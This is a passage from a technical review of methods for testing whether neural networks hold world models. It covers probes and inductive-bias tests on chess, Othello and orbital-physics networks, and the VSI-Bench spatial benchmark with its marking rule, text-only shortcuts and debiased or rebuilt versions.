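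In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) use legal continuations to test a state that the model writes down. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked for the resulting position in standard notation. Comparing the boards square by square can be misleading, because a board that lacks only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but isn't a possible chess position.

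Precision is the share of random m-move sequences legal from the predicted board that are also legal from the true board. Recall is the same measure with the two boards swapped. With m = 4, average precision fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves of a game to 0.015 after 50. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after 5 moves.

The choice of m matters because errors multiply. If each move has an 88% chance of being legal on the true board, the score is 0.88 when m is 1 and about 0.60 when m is 4. A small m can also miss errors. Every sequence of four moves is legal on both of the two Connect-4 boards with 10 and 20 disks in a column, so the score would be perfect even though the boards differ. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the wording of the prompt. The format favours models that can write out a board over networks like Othello-GPT, which can only output moves.

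### Which state a network needs

All these tests assume that a network should recover the full state. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li and colleagues test whether a model keeps the full state or only what it needs. They describe a row of containers holding various objects, and a language model must list the actions that turn the current arrangement into a target one. The model has to know where every object is to predict the effect of any action, but it can choose the best next action if it knows only which object to handle next and the direction in which that object lies.

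A version of Llama-2 trained on the task produced legal actions 97% of the time and reached the target in 88% of cases. Probes recovered the next object and its direction well but mostly failed to recover the full arrangement. These probes used the activations that produce the next action. When Li and colleagues instead used the activations at the words naming each object, they could recover its container almost perfectly.

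The Othello test can't separate the two explanations, because the legal moves reveal most of the board, so a network that keeps only what it needs to predict them will keep nearly the whole board. The Manhattan test separates them better, because a network trained on shortest paths could plan the whole route at the start and then output it without tracking the taxi's location. Such a network would do very well until the first detour, much as the shortest-path network did.

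The random-walk network also organises its map around what its task requires. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by their legal turns, which gave 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the activation pattern was closer to the average of its own group than to any other group's. In a smaller network they followed through training, these groups appeared before the individual intersections became distinct. Researchers using inductive bias probes, which test what a network learns from small new datasets, have criticised such grouping. In Manhattan, however, it makes the network more reliable, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns can still choose a legal turn.

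## Testing for Newton's laws by retraining on small datasets

The Manhattan tests examine a finished network's answers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead retrain a network on a small new dataset and examine how it generalises. Many rules can fit a small dataset, and a learning system's inductive bias is the kinds of rule it tends to learn. If a network's knowledge of orbits is organised around Newton's laws, it should generalise sensibly from a few examples of a new quantity that depends on masses, positions and velocities.

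The method is called an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. For a world with a finite number of states, it works like this:

1. The tester postulates a world model, which specifies the state that each input leads to.
2. The tester gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and labels 100 inputs accordingly.
3. A copy of the network trains on these 100 examples and then labels other inputs.
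4. The tester repeats this with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Many sets of answers can be consistent with the examples, so the scores compare the answers with each other. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the share of pairs of inputs in the same state that get the same answer. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the share of pairs in different states that get different answers. These scores serve much the same purposes as compression and distinction in the Manhattan test.

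Suppose the inputs are four routes from the hall of the small flat, and the copies train on other routes to the same two rooms. The table shows the answers after three retrainings.

| Route from the hall | Final room | Retraining 1 | Retraining 2 | Retraining 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: west | Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: north, south, west | Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: north, west | Bedroom | 0 | 0 | 1 |
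| D: west, east, north, west | Bedroom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *True labels (kitchen, bedroom)* | | *1, 0* | *0, 1* | *1, 1* |

The same-state pairs are AB and CD, which gives six comparisons over three retrainings. The answers agree in five, so R-IB is 5/6, or 0.83. The four different-state pairs give 12 comparisons, and the answers differ in six, so D-IB is 0.50. Perfect answers would score 1 on R-IB and 0.67 on D-IB, because the two rooms share a label in the third retraining. Over many retrainings, two states share a label half the time, so a perfect network's D-IB would average 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

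A network that always answers "1" gets a perfect R-IB and the lowest possible D-IB. A network that answers at random gives different answers on half of the pairs, as a perfect network does, so only R-IB distinguishes the two.

### Orbits and forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of up to ten planets and their star at intervals of a week or six months. The transformer's error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

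The state is a list of six numbers for the masses, relative position and relative velocity. In each of the 100 small datasets, the label was a weighted sum of these numbers. The score for a pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ is −E[(m(x₁) − m(x₂))²], where m is a retrained network and E is the average over all retrainings. Vafa and colleagues compared these scores with those of an oracle, a simple model that learns from the true state. The scores matched poorly. The networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

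They then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the force vectors poorly. An oracle that used the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted them well.

Under Newton's law, the size of the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. To see which law the network's predictions followed, researchers retrained it on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems, then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to its predictions. Symbolic regression produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another, cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), doesn't contain the distance. From the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's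 law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were random draws from one test set, and a single retrained network computes a single function. The differences between the fitted formulas are better evidence that no simple formula fitted the network's predictions well, which still counts against the network using Newton's law.

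The test also requires the model to predict the size of the force, which is hard to infer from the orbits. When a star is far heavier than its planet, the planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so positions alone don't determine the force. This can't explain all of the failures. The solar-system test rescaled the forces in each orbit, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant, and the formula test included two labelled points from every test orbit. The model also failed on a version with two bodies of similar mass, where the resulting formula was m₁/exp(r).

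In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions from an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt didn't label the ten values as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor.

### Othello and a line of positions

The simplest test world is a line of up to five positions, where an agent moves left, moves right or stays. Vafa compares it to a frog jumping between lily pads in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* With five positions, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but its R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB was 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step, had an R-IB of 0.78 and a D-IB of 0.92.

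The Othello results are harder to interpret. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of networks retrained to judge which colour has more discs. RNNs are an old type of network that processes its input one step at a time, and Mamba-2 is a recent type that does the same.

| Network | Weights before retraining | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on disc majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | Random | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
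| RNN | Trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer | Random | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 | Random | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | Trained on Othello | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Learning Othello made the transformer far better at a task that depends on the board, although by the two scores it became worse at using the board. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores do better on such tasks, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on three tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). These figures omit the sign, and all three correlations are negative over the ten networks in the paper's tables. The RNN with random weights has by far the highest ratio, 22.8, because almost random answers give a D-IB close to 1. The scores are therefore a doubtful guide to how well a network will learn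 new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also suspected that, instead of using the full state, the networks group states with the same legal next moves, such as the kitchen and the bedroom in the flat. To test this, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same moves and 0.63 on pairs with different moves. On the line, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. It was therefore worse at separating states that allow the same moves, and all five types of network showed this gap. When the researchers retrained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

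Part of the gap may come from how close the states are to each other. On the line, the three middle positions allow the same moves, but they are also closer together, averaging 1.3 steps apart compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that gave similar answers for nearby positions would show the same gap.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives better support by comparing individual squares. Linear probes read a square more accurately if it affects which moves are legal next, but they read the other squares better than chance too. The paper traces this difference to training. Predicting the next move directly strengthens only the representation of squares that matter for it. The other squares get an indirect signal, because later predictions draw on earlier activations and the same weights operate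 at every point in the game. This signal is weaker, so the network represents those squares less robustly.

### What the scores depend on

Vafa and colleagues argue that their method avoids a problem with Othello probes, whose results depend on how the discs are labelled. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs lead to the same state. Two lists of moves that produce the same board in black and white also produce the same board in "mine" and "yours", provided that the board shows whose turn it is, which can usually be worked out from the number of discs. The argument is correct for these two scores, which therefore avoid one source of format bias.

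The tester still chooses what counts as a state. If the tester defined the state of the flat as only the set of legal next moves, the kitchen and the bedroom, which allow the same moves, would count as one state, and a network that confused them would no longer lose points.

The score also depends on which functions the test allows. Random labels ignore any similarity between states, so the test can penalise a network that tends to give similar boards similar labels, even though that tendency is often sensible. The orbital test instead requires labels to vary smoothly with the state, so its results depend on how the state is encoded. For example, if three planets are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the middle one is closer to the first when the state records distance, but closer to the last when it records 1/r² (1, 0.25 and 0.06). Both encodings hold the same information, but they differ in which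 states are similar and which functions are linear.

The amount of retraining also changes the results. Retraining the Othello transformer on 500 examples instead of 10 lowers its R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raises its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. Its R-IB is the highest of the five networks with 10 examples and the third highest with 500. The LSTM has the highest R-IB after 10 training steps and almost the lowest after 500.

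### Damage from retraining

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that retraining can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared retraining with a linear probe on the unchanged network. The table gives the results for force on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
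|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Nonlinear probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Retraining changed the weights most in the network's deeper layers, where the activations also changed greatly. For the neurons that changed most, the correlation with a planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass.

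They also found the opposite error. Networks trained to predict a simulated supernova did badly, and a linear probe for the internal energy correctly showed that they had learned little (a correlation of 0.21). Retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, so a tester would have credited the networks with something they learned during the test.

The contrast between 0.91 and 0.05 probably overstates the damage from retraining. The probe learned from varied orbits and the retrained network from a narrow range of them, so the data may account for part of the gap. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to probe using results on the same 50 test sets. Retraining only the last layer should leave the earlier layers intact, but it still did much worse than the probe. A single star mass can't explain the strange formulas in the original study either, because Vafa and colleagues describe a retraining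 set for that test with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

A correlation of 0.91 is also weak evidence for the inverse-square law. For distances spread evenly between 1 and 2, distance has a correlation of −0.96 with 1/r², so a probe that read only distance would also score very well. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and two simpler candidates had no 1/r² term. The probe also did poorly on parts of the real solar system, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus.

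A linear probe can find information about force that the network doesn't use when it is retrained on a new task. Together, the two studies suggest that the orbital network holds a good deal of information related to force, but not in a form that lets it learn Newton's law from a few examples.

### How positions enter the network

How the network receives positions may explain part of this. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, which ranges from −50 to 50 times the Earth–Sun distance, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network initially represents each token as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones.

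Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the published network's tokens with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network without a good map can't compute distances, let alone forces. In small experiments with waves, they found that 1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, with ten times as many bins, an equally good map needs about 14 times as much data. The poor map can't be an absolute barrier, though, because the network predicts positions very accurately. Its later layers may repair the map.

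Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors now built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the training inputs largely fixed this. The transformers' internal representations depended on how many past positions they received as input.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
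|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network can estimate velocity from just two positions and use Newton's laws to calculate the next one. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue along it. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, so a test based on prediction accuracy would have misidentified it as the Newtonian one.

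These results come from linear probes, and which network looks better depends on the choice of target, just as it depended on the choice of disc labels in Othello. The orbits were also simpler than the original ones, because the star's pull had the same strength in every system. The force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, and a network didn't need to infer any masses.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and the retraining but changed the pretraining. One version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and also how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved. They retrained each version on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when they match. Over 16 orbits, the cosine averaged 0.34 for the standard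 network and 0.54 for the modified one, which scored higher on 13 of the orbits. These results come from a single pretraining run of each version.

The modified network had the best average of the nine versions they tested, but another version predicted the orbits with less than half its squared error. As in the Kepler experiments, the best predictor of orbits wasn't the best source of information about force. The direction of the force is also an easier target than Newton's law. The force always points from the planet to the star, so a network can get the direction right from their relative positions, without any information about masses or inverse squares. Coordinates relative to the star supply almost exactly those positions.

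## Questions about rooms on video: VSI-Bench

Researchers had to retrain the orbital network to test it on forces. Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, can answer in words, so researchers mostly test their spatial knowledge with questions. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a widely used set of 5,130 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos came with labelled 3D scans, so a program could fill in question templates and compute the answers for seven of the eight tasks. People wrote the questions for the eighth, route planning.

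Four tasks ask for a number:

- Object count: how many objects of one kind are in the room (always at least two).
- Absolute distance: the metres between the closest points of two objects.
- Object size: an object's longest dimension in centimetres.
- Room size: the floor area in square metres.

The other four are multiple-choice:

- Relative distance: which of four objects is closest to a fifth.
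- Relative direction: where an object is for someone who stands by the sofa, say, and faces the television. Easy questions have two options, medium ones three and hard ones four.
- Route plan: which turns take a robot from one object to another.
- Appearance order: the order in which four kinds of object first appear in the video.

Yang and colleagues had people answer a sample of 400 questions, with unlimited time and viewings. The people averaged 79%, 33 points above the best model of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Render to Reason* (October 2026), Wu, Xiao and colleagues came much closer to the human average, reaching 75.3% by also training their model to predict a room's layout from a viewpoint it hadn't seen.

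The table shows these results by task and includes the human scores listed in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The "constant answer" column gives the score from always choosing the most common answer. The columns for people and Gemini 1.5 Pro cover the sample of 400, and the others cover the full set.

| Task | Constant answer | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Wu and colleagues (2026) |
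|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 62.1 | 94.3 | 49.6 | 73.4 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 | 47.0 | 28.8 | 65.8 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 60.4 | 58.6 | 79.3 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 76.5 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 | 94.7 | 46.0 | 79.0 |
| Relative direction | 47.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 94.0 |
| Route plan | 28.4 | 95.8 | 42.0 | 47.4 |
| Appearance order | 25.2 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 87.1 |
| **Average** | **35.5** | **79.2** | **48.8** | **75.3** |

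In 2024, people led by an average of 45 points on the five tasks that don't involve measuring, but by only 5 or 6 points on the three that do. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already ahead of people on room size. The 2026 model is 23 points ahead of people on the measurement tasks and 20 points behind on the other five. These differences largely cancel out, so the overall averages for people and the model are only 4 points apart.

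Other specialised models from 2026 have similar averages: 73.2 in *SpaceMind++* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 73.0 in *SpatialSpeak* (2026), 72.3 in *SpatialMind* (2026) and 69.7 in *World As a Program* (2026). General-purpose models score lower. Zhao and colleagues list 55.0 for GPT-5 and 56.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, although *ReVSI* (2026), a reworking of the benchmark, reports 60.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

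The prompt also affects the score. On the sample of 400, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.8 when the video came before the question, 46.3 when the question came first and 50.9 when it received the video twice. Asking it to think step by step lowered its average by about 4%.

### Mean relative accuracy

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a numerical answer can earn partial credit. Yang and colleagues call their marking rule mean relative accuracy (MRA):

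MRA = (1/10) · Σ 1[|ŷ − y|/y < 1 − θ], summed over θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the answer, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of ten pass-or-fail tests that the answer passes. The tests have tolerances of 50%, 45% and so on down to 5%.

Suppose two objects are 2.5 metres apart and a model answers 2.8. The error is 0.3/2.5, or 12%, which is within the eight tolerances from 15% to 50%, so the answer scores 0.8.

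The rule penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If the true distance is 2.5 metres, an answer of 3.75 metres is too large by a factor of 1.5. Its error is 50%, so it fails all ten tests. An answer of 1.67 metres is too small by the same factor, but its error is only 33%, so it passes four tests and scores 0.4. A model can therefore raise its average score by answering low when a distance is uncertain. If a distance is equally likely to be 2 or 3 metres, always answering 2 scores 0.7 on average, 2.5 scores 0.6 and 3 scores 0.5. Three models with the same information about the room could therefore get different scores.

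Because the tolerance is a percentage, the rule is also stricter for short distances. An error of 30 centimetres scores 0.3 if the true distance is 0.8 metres and 1 if it is 8 metres. This favours systems whose errors grow in proportion to distance over systems whose error stays fixed, such as those that store a map on a coarse grid. Most models in *ReVSI* scored higher on absolute distance after the benchmark dropped distances under a metre and added long ones. The paper attributes this to the marking rule, since the models' errors in metres increased noticeably only beyond about 6 metres.

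The same rule applies to counting, with odd results. Answering "3" when there are two chairs scores 0, but answering "2" when there are three scores 0.4. About 53% of the correct counts in VSI-Bench are 2, yet always answering "2" scores 62%. Partial credit would account for the extra 9 points if a little under a quarter of the correct counts were 3.

### Averaging order and distance

The overall score is the plain average of the eight tasks. Only three of them need metres, so a system can score very well without being able to estimate lengths in metres. Suppose such a system answers every question correctly about counting, direction, routes, order of appearance and which object is closer. It scores 100 on those five tasks. If it gives the most common answer on the other three, it scores 32.0, 29.9 and 33.1, for an overall average of 74.4, about the same as the best 2026 model.

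Suppose a second system has a map of the room with the right proportions but makes everything 1.5 times too large. The map contains everything the first system knows about order and direction, plus all the ratios between distances. The second system also scores 100 on five tasks, but it scores 0 on every measurement, so its average is 62.5. A third system has the same map at a scale 1.5 times too small. It scores 40 on absolute distance and 40 on object size, but 0 on room size because its areas are 2.25 times too small. Its average is 72.5.

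| System | Five tasks without metres | Three measurement tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and direction, with typical values for measurements | 100 each | 32.0, 29.9, 33.1 | 74.4 |
| Correct proportions, 1.5 times too large | 100 each | 0, 0, 0 | 62.5 |
| Correct proportions, 1.5 times too small | 100 each | 40, 40, 0 | 72.5 |

The system with the least information about the room scores highest. The two maps need only one more number, the scale, to get full marks, but their scores suggest that they contain almost no information about distances. Their scores differ by 10 points only because the marking rule penalises overestimates more than underestimates.

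Real systems can have this problem. Gu and colleagues build a 3D map of each room from video, but the network that supplies the geometry uses a relative scale instead of metres, so the language model has to get the scale elsewhere, perhaps from the usual sizes of familiar objects. Their model scores 89.7 on relative direction and 62.4 on absolute distance, though they don't show how much of the difference is due to scale.

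### Scores without the video

A high score could also come from guessing what rooms usually contain. Yang and colleagues checked for this by asking the same questions without the video. GPT-4o scored 14.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.3. Both scores are below the constant-answer baseline, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark requires the video.

But a low blind score may only mean that a model tends not to guess. GPT-4o scored 0.1 on blind counting, where always answering "2" would have scored 62. LongVILA-8B, an open model, often answered "2" and scored 47.4 on counting without the video, but only about 29 with it.

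In a similar test in *ReVSI*, models estimated the sizes of objects from a completely black video. InternVL3.5-8B scored 50.3 on the black video and 65.0 on the real one, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.7 and 65.3. The paper treats Qwen's lower score on the black video as a sign that the model relies on visual input. The score shows that Qwen avoids inventing sizes when the video is black, but it may still use typical sizes with a real video.

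Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, tested how much a model could learn to answer without seeing the video. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Training raised its score by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7).

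Patterns in the text can therefore account for a gain nearly as large as the one with video. The model may still have learned to work out from the video some answers it could otherwise only guess, so 18.8 of the 20.4 points did not necessarily come from shortcuts. But the higher score alone is very weak evidence that training improved the model's spatial knowledge.

### The test-set stress test

Most benchmarks don't come with training questions, so Brown and colleagues propose that designers look for shortcuts in the test questions themselves before releasing them. Their stress test uses cross-validation:

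1. Split the questions at random into five groups, or folds.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Test the model on the fifth fold, still without any video. A multiple-choice question scores the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and a numerical question scores the MRA of its answer.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.

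Every question then has a bias score from a model that never trained on that question, and the average of these scores measures how much of the benchmark can be answered from the text alone. Brown and colleagues subtract the score the model got before training, to separate what it learned from what it already knew. They used Qwen2-7B, and the whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU.

On VSI-Bench, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, a gain of 17.9 points calculated from unrounded scores. The gain was larger on numerical questions (21.9) than on multiple-choice ones (13.6). It was still 17.0 points when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same fold, so that having the same room in both training and test folds could not raise the score.

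An ordinary blind test, without training, would not have detected most of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images, both close to chance for four options. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the test questions lowered its score by only 0.7 points. The answers given without images mostly reflect general knowledge.

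Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, a simpler model that predicts answers from a few hand-picked features of each question. For object size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object and scored 61.4, while people who watched the videos scored 60.4 on their sample of the same task. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and beds average 216 with a standard deviation of 17. Relying on averages works so well partly because the marking rule gives high scores to answers that are roughly right. An answer of 216 for a bed one standard deviation longer or shorter than average still scores about 0.9.

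### Pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

Once every question has a bias score, a designer can remove the worst ones. Brown and colleagues call their method iterative bias pruning:

1. Calculate the bias score of every remaining question.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, remove a batch of the highest-scoring questions.
4. Return to the first step, unless the total number removed has reached a chosen limit.

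Repeated scoring matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, if 100 counting questions include 53 with the answer 2 and 23 with the answer 3, removing 40 of the questions with the answer 2 makes 3 the most common answer. The questions with the answer 3 then become the easier ones to guess.

To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the repaired benchmark they released, Brown and colleagues wrote separate filters by hand for each type of question instead of using this algorithm. The filters use statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B's results after the model was trained on 10,000 similar questions.

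| Questions | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 2,362 after the hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| About 2,360 after automatic pruning within each type | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| About 2,360 after random removal | – | – | 12.4 |

The filters lowered the blind score by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4. Removing questions at random left the difference between the two scores unchanged, so the difference widened because of which questions were removed, not how many. The filters only partly fixed the benchmark, though. On the remaining questions, the same training still raised the model's blind score by 11.7 points and its score with video by 17.4. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the stress test on the pruned set, so new shortcuts may have appeared. For four of the seven models they tested, the difference changed by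 less than a point.

The filters also changed the mix of relative-direction questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium questions and 68.9% of the hard ones, but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the easy share rose from 22% to 55%. Easy questions have only two options, so random guessing now gets 40% of relative-direction questions right, up from 34%, if each question counts equally. Scores on the old and new sets therefore aren't comparable, and Brown and colleagues advise against using the new set as a direct replacement.

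Zhao and colleagues' two models scored 56.4 and 57.0 on the debiased set, 6.3 points lower than on the original set. They note that these scores still exceed those of the best proprietary models on the original set. The small drop is encouraging, but the proprietary models answered a different set of questions, so a fairer comparison would test them on the debiased set too.

It is also debatable whether relying on typical sizes should count as a shortcut. Knowing how long beds usually are is knowledge about the world, and Yang and colleagues describe people judging sizes by comparison with familiar objects. If someone sees a bed from an awkward angle and thinks it is between 190 and 250 centimetres long, an answer near the average of 216 would be sensible in a real home. That answer will be wrong more often on a test that has dropped many of the average-sized beds. The debiased set therefore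 favours systems that measure from the image over those that combine the image with knowledge of typical sizes. That is reasonable for a test of visual measurement, but less so for a test of world models.

### Rebuilding the questions

*ReVSI* replaces the questions instead of deleting some of them. Its team relabelled the objects in 381 scenes, corrected wrong sizes, added missing objects, and checked every question by hand. They also made separate versions for models that see 16, 32 or 64 frames, because an object in the video may not be visible in the frames a model receives. The new set leaves out questions about appearance order and keeps the original marking rules.

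The rebuilt benchmark reverses the order of two leading models. The averages in the table cover only the seven tasks that both benchmarks share.

| Task | Wu and colleagues: VSI-Bench | Wu and colleagues: ReVSI | Gemini 3 Pro: VSI-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro: ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 73.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| Absolute distance | 65.8 | 74.0 | 38.3 | 54.7 |
| Object size | 79.3 | 67.3 | 73.0 | 79.3 |
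| Room size | 76.5 | 58.5 | 47.4 | 51.9 |
| Relative distance | 79.0 | 41.3 | 70.0 | 68.1 |
| Relative direction | 94.0 | 51.6 | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| Route plan | 47.4 | 46.6 | 65.3 | 56.4 |
| **Average** | **73.6** | **54.5** | **57.2** | **60.9** |

The specialised model's drop in score must come partly from the loss of shortcuts, especially in counting, but unfamiliar wording may also contribute. VSI-Bench asks only which object is closest, while ReVSI also asks which is farthest and adds direction questions in which the viewer faces away from an object. A model trained on thousands of "closest" questions might answer with the closest object out of habit, even if it knows which one is farthest. VSI-Bench would then overstate the model's spatial knowledge, and ReVSI would understate it. Scoring the old and new wordings separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

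*ReVSI* also tested models on videos from which it had removed every frame showing the objects to be counted, so the correct answer was always 0. People got every question right, while GPT-5.2 got 74.0% right and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%. Six models fine-tuned for spatial questions got between 0% and 8.1%. These six were clearly not reporting what was in the video, but they may also have learned that 0 is not an acceptable answer, because most such models are trained on questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench's, where the answer is never below 2.

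Models without this training change much less between the two benchmarks. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) improves a general model's reasoning without training it further, and the resulting system scores 61.4 on VSI-Bench and 60.2 on ReVSI. Some specialised systems also do well on ReVSI. The best version in *World As a Program*, which reasons with a programmable 3D representation of the scene, scores 66.1, which is 5.2 points above Gemini 3 Pro. On absolute distance it scores 77.1, well above Gemini's 54.7. Explicit 3D positions suit these benchmarks because so many of the questions ask for distances and directions.

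### Why format bias remains

Deleting questions can remove points that systems earned through shortcuts, but it doesn't change how systems that have the knowledge are scored. VSI-Bench-Debiased still requires answers in metres and centimetres, which are scored by MRA, and it includes the same multiple-choice tasks.

For example, each of the two maps with the wrong scale gets the same mark on every question within a task. Deleting questions therefore cannot change their scores of 62.5 and 72.5, as long as the overall score is the average of the eight tasks. The system that represents only order and direction would probably score below 74.4 on the debiased set, because typical values are less often right there, but it would keep full marks on the five tasks that don't need them.

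The designer would have to change the marking rule to treat the two maps alike. The rule could use the ratio between the answer and the true value, so that answers 1.5 times too large and 1.5 times too small count as equal errors. To give both maps credit for their correct proportions, the benchmark would also need questions that don't depend on scale, such as how many times farther the sofa is from the door than from the table.

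## The same spatial question in different formats

Some VSI-Bench tasks require numerical answers and others are multiple choice, but the questions also differ, so the benchmark's scores don't show how much the answer format affects performance. A matched-format comparison can measure this effect by giving the same models the same items in two or more formats.

Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 on one version of a test and 50, 40 and 30 on another. The second version is harder, but both rank the models in the same order. If the second set of scores is 30, 40 and 50 instead, the order reverses, so scores on at least one version probably depend on something besides the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

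A change in the models' ranking between formats suggests format bias but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows whether the models hold the same information, and small samples can also change the ranking by chance. A stable ranking doesn't rule out bias either. If all the models hold spatial information in the same form, a format that penalises that form lowers all their scores together. To distinguish a format that is harder for every model from one that changes their ranking, a comparison needs several models, enough questions and scores well above chance.

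### Choosing an answer or producing one

Answer options help a model because it can guess, eliminate wrong answers and get credit for near misses. In the small flat from the introduction, the distance from the kitchen to the study is 5 metres. Suppose the options are 2, 5, 8 and 11 metres. A system with no information about the flat has a 25% chance of guessing right. A system that has only the outer dimensions can eliminate 11, because no two points in an 8-by-6-metre flat are more than 10 metres apart, and this raises its chance to 33%. A system that estimates 5.6 metres will choose 5, the nearest option, but if it had to give the distance to the nearest metre, it would answer 6 and be wrong. Widely spaced options therefore favour systems with a roughly correct map.

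Guessing is the easiest of these to correct for. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 0.25)/0.75. If its score on the open-ended version is close to k, guessing alone can explain the gap between the formats.

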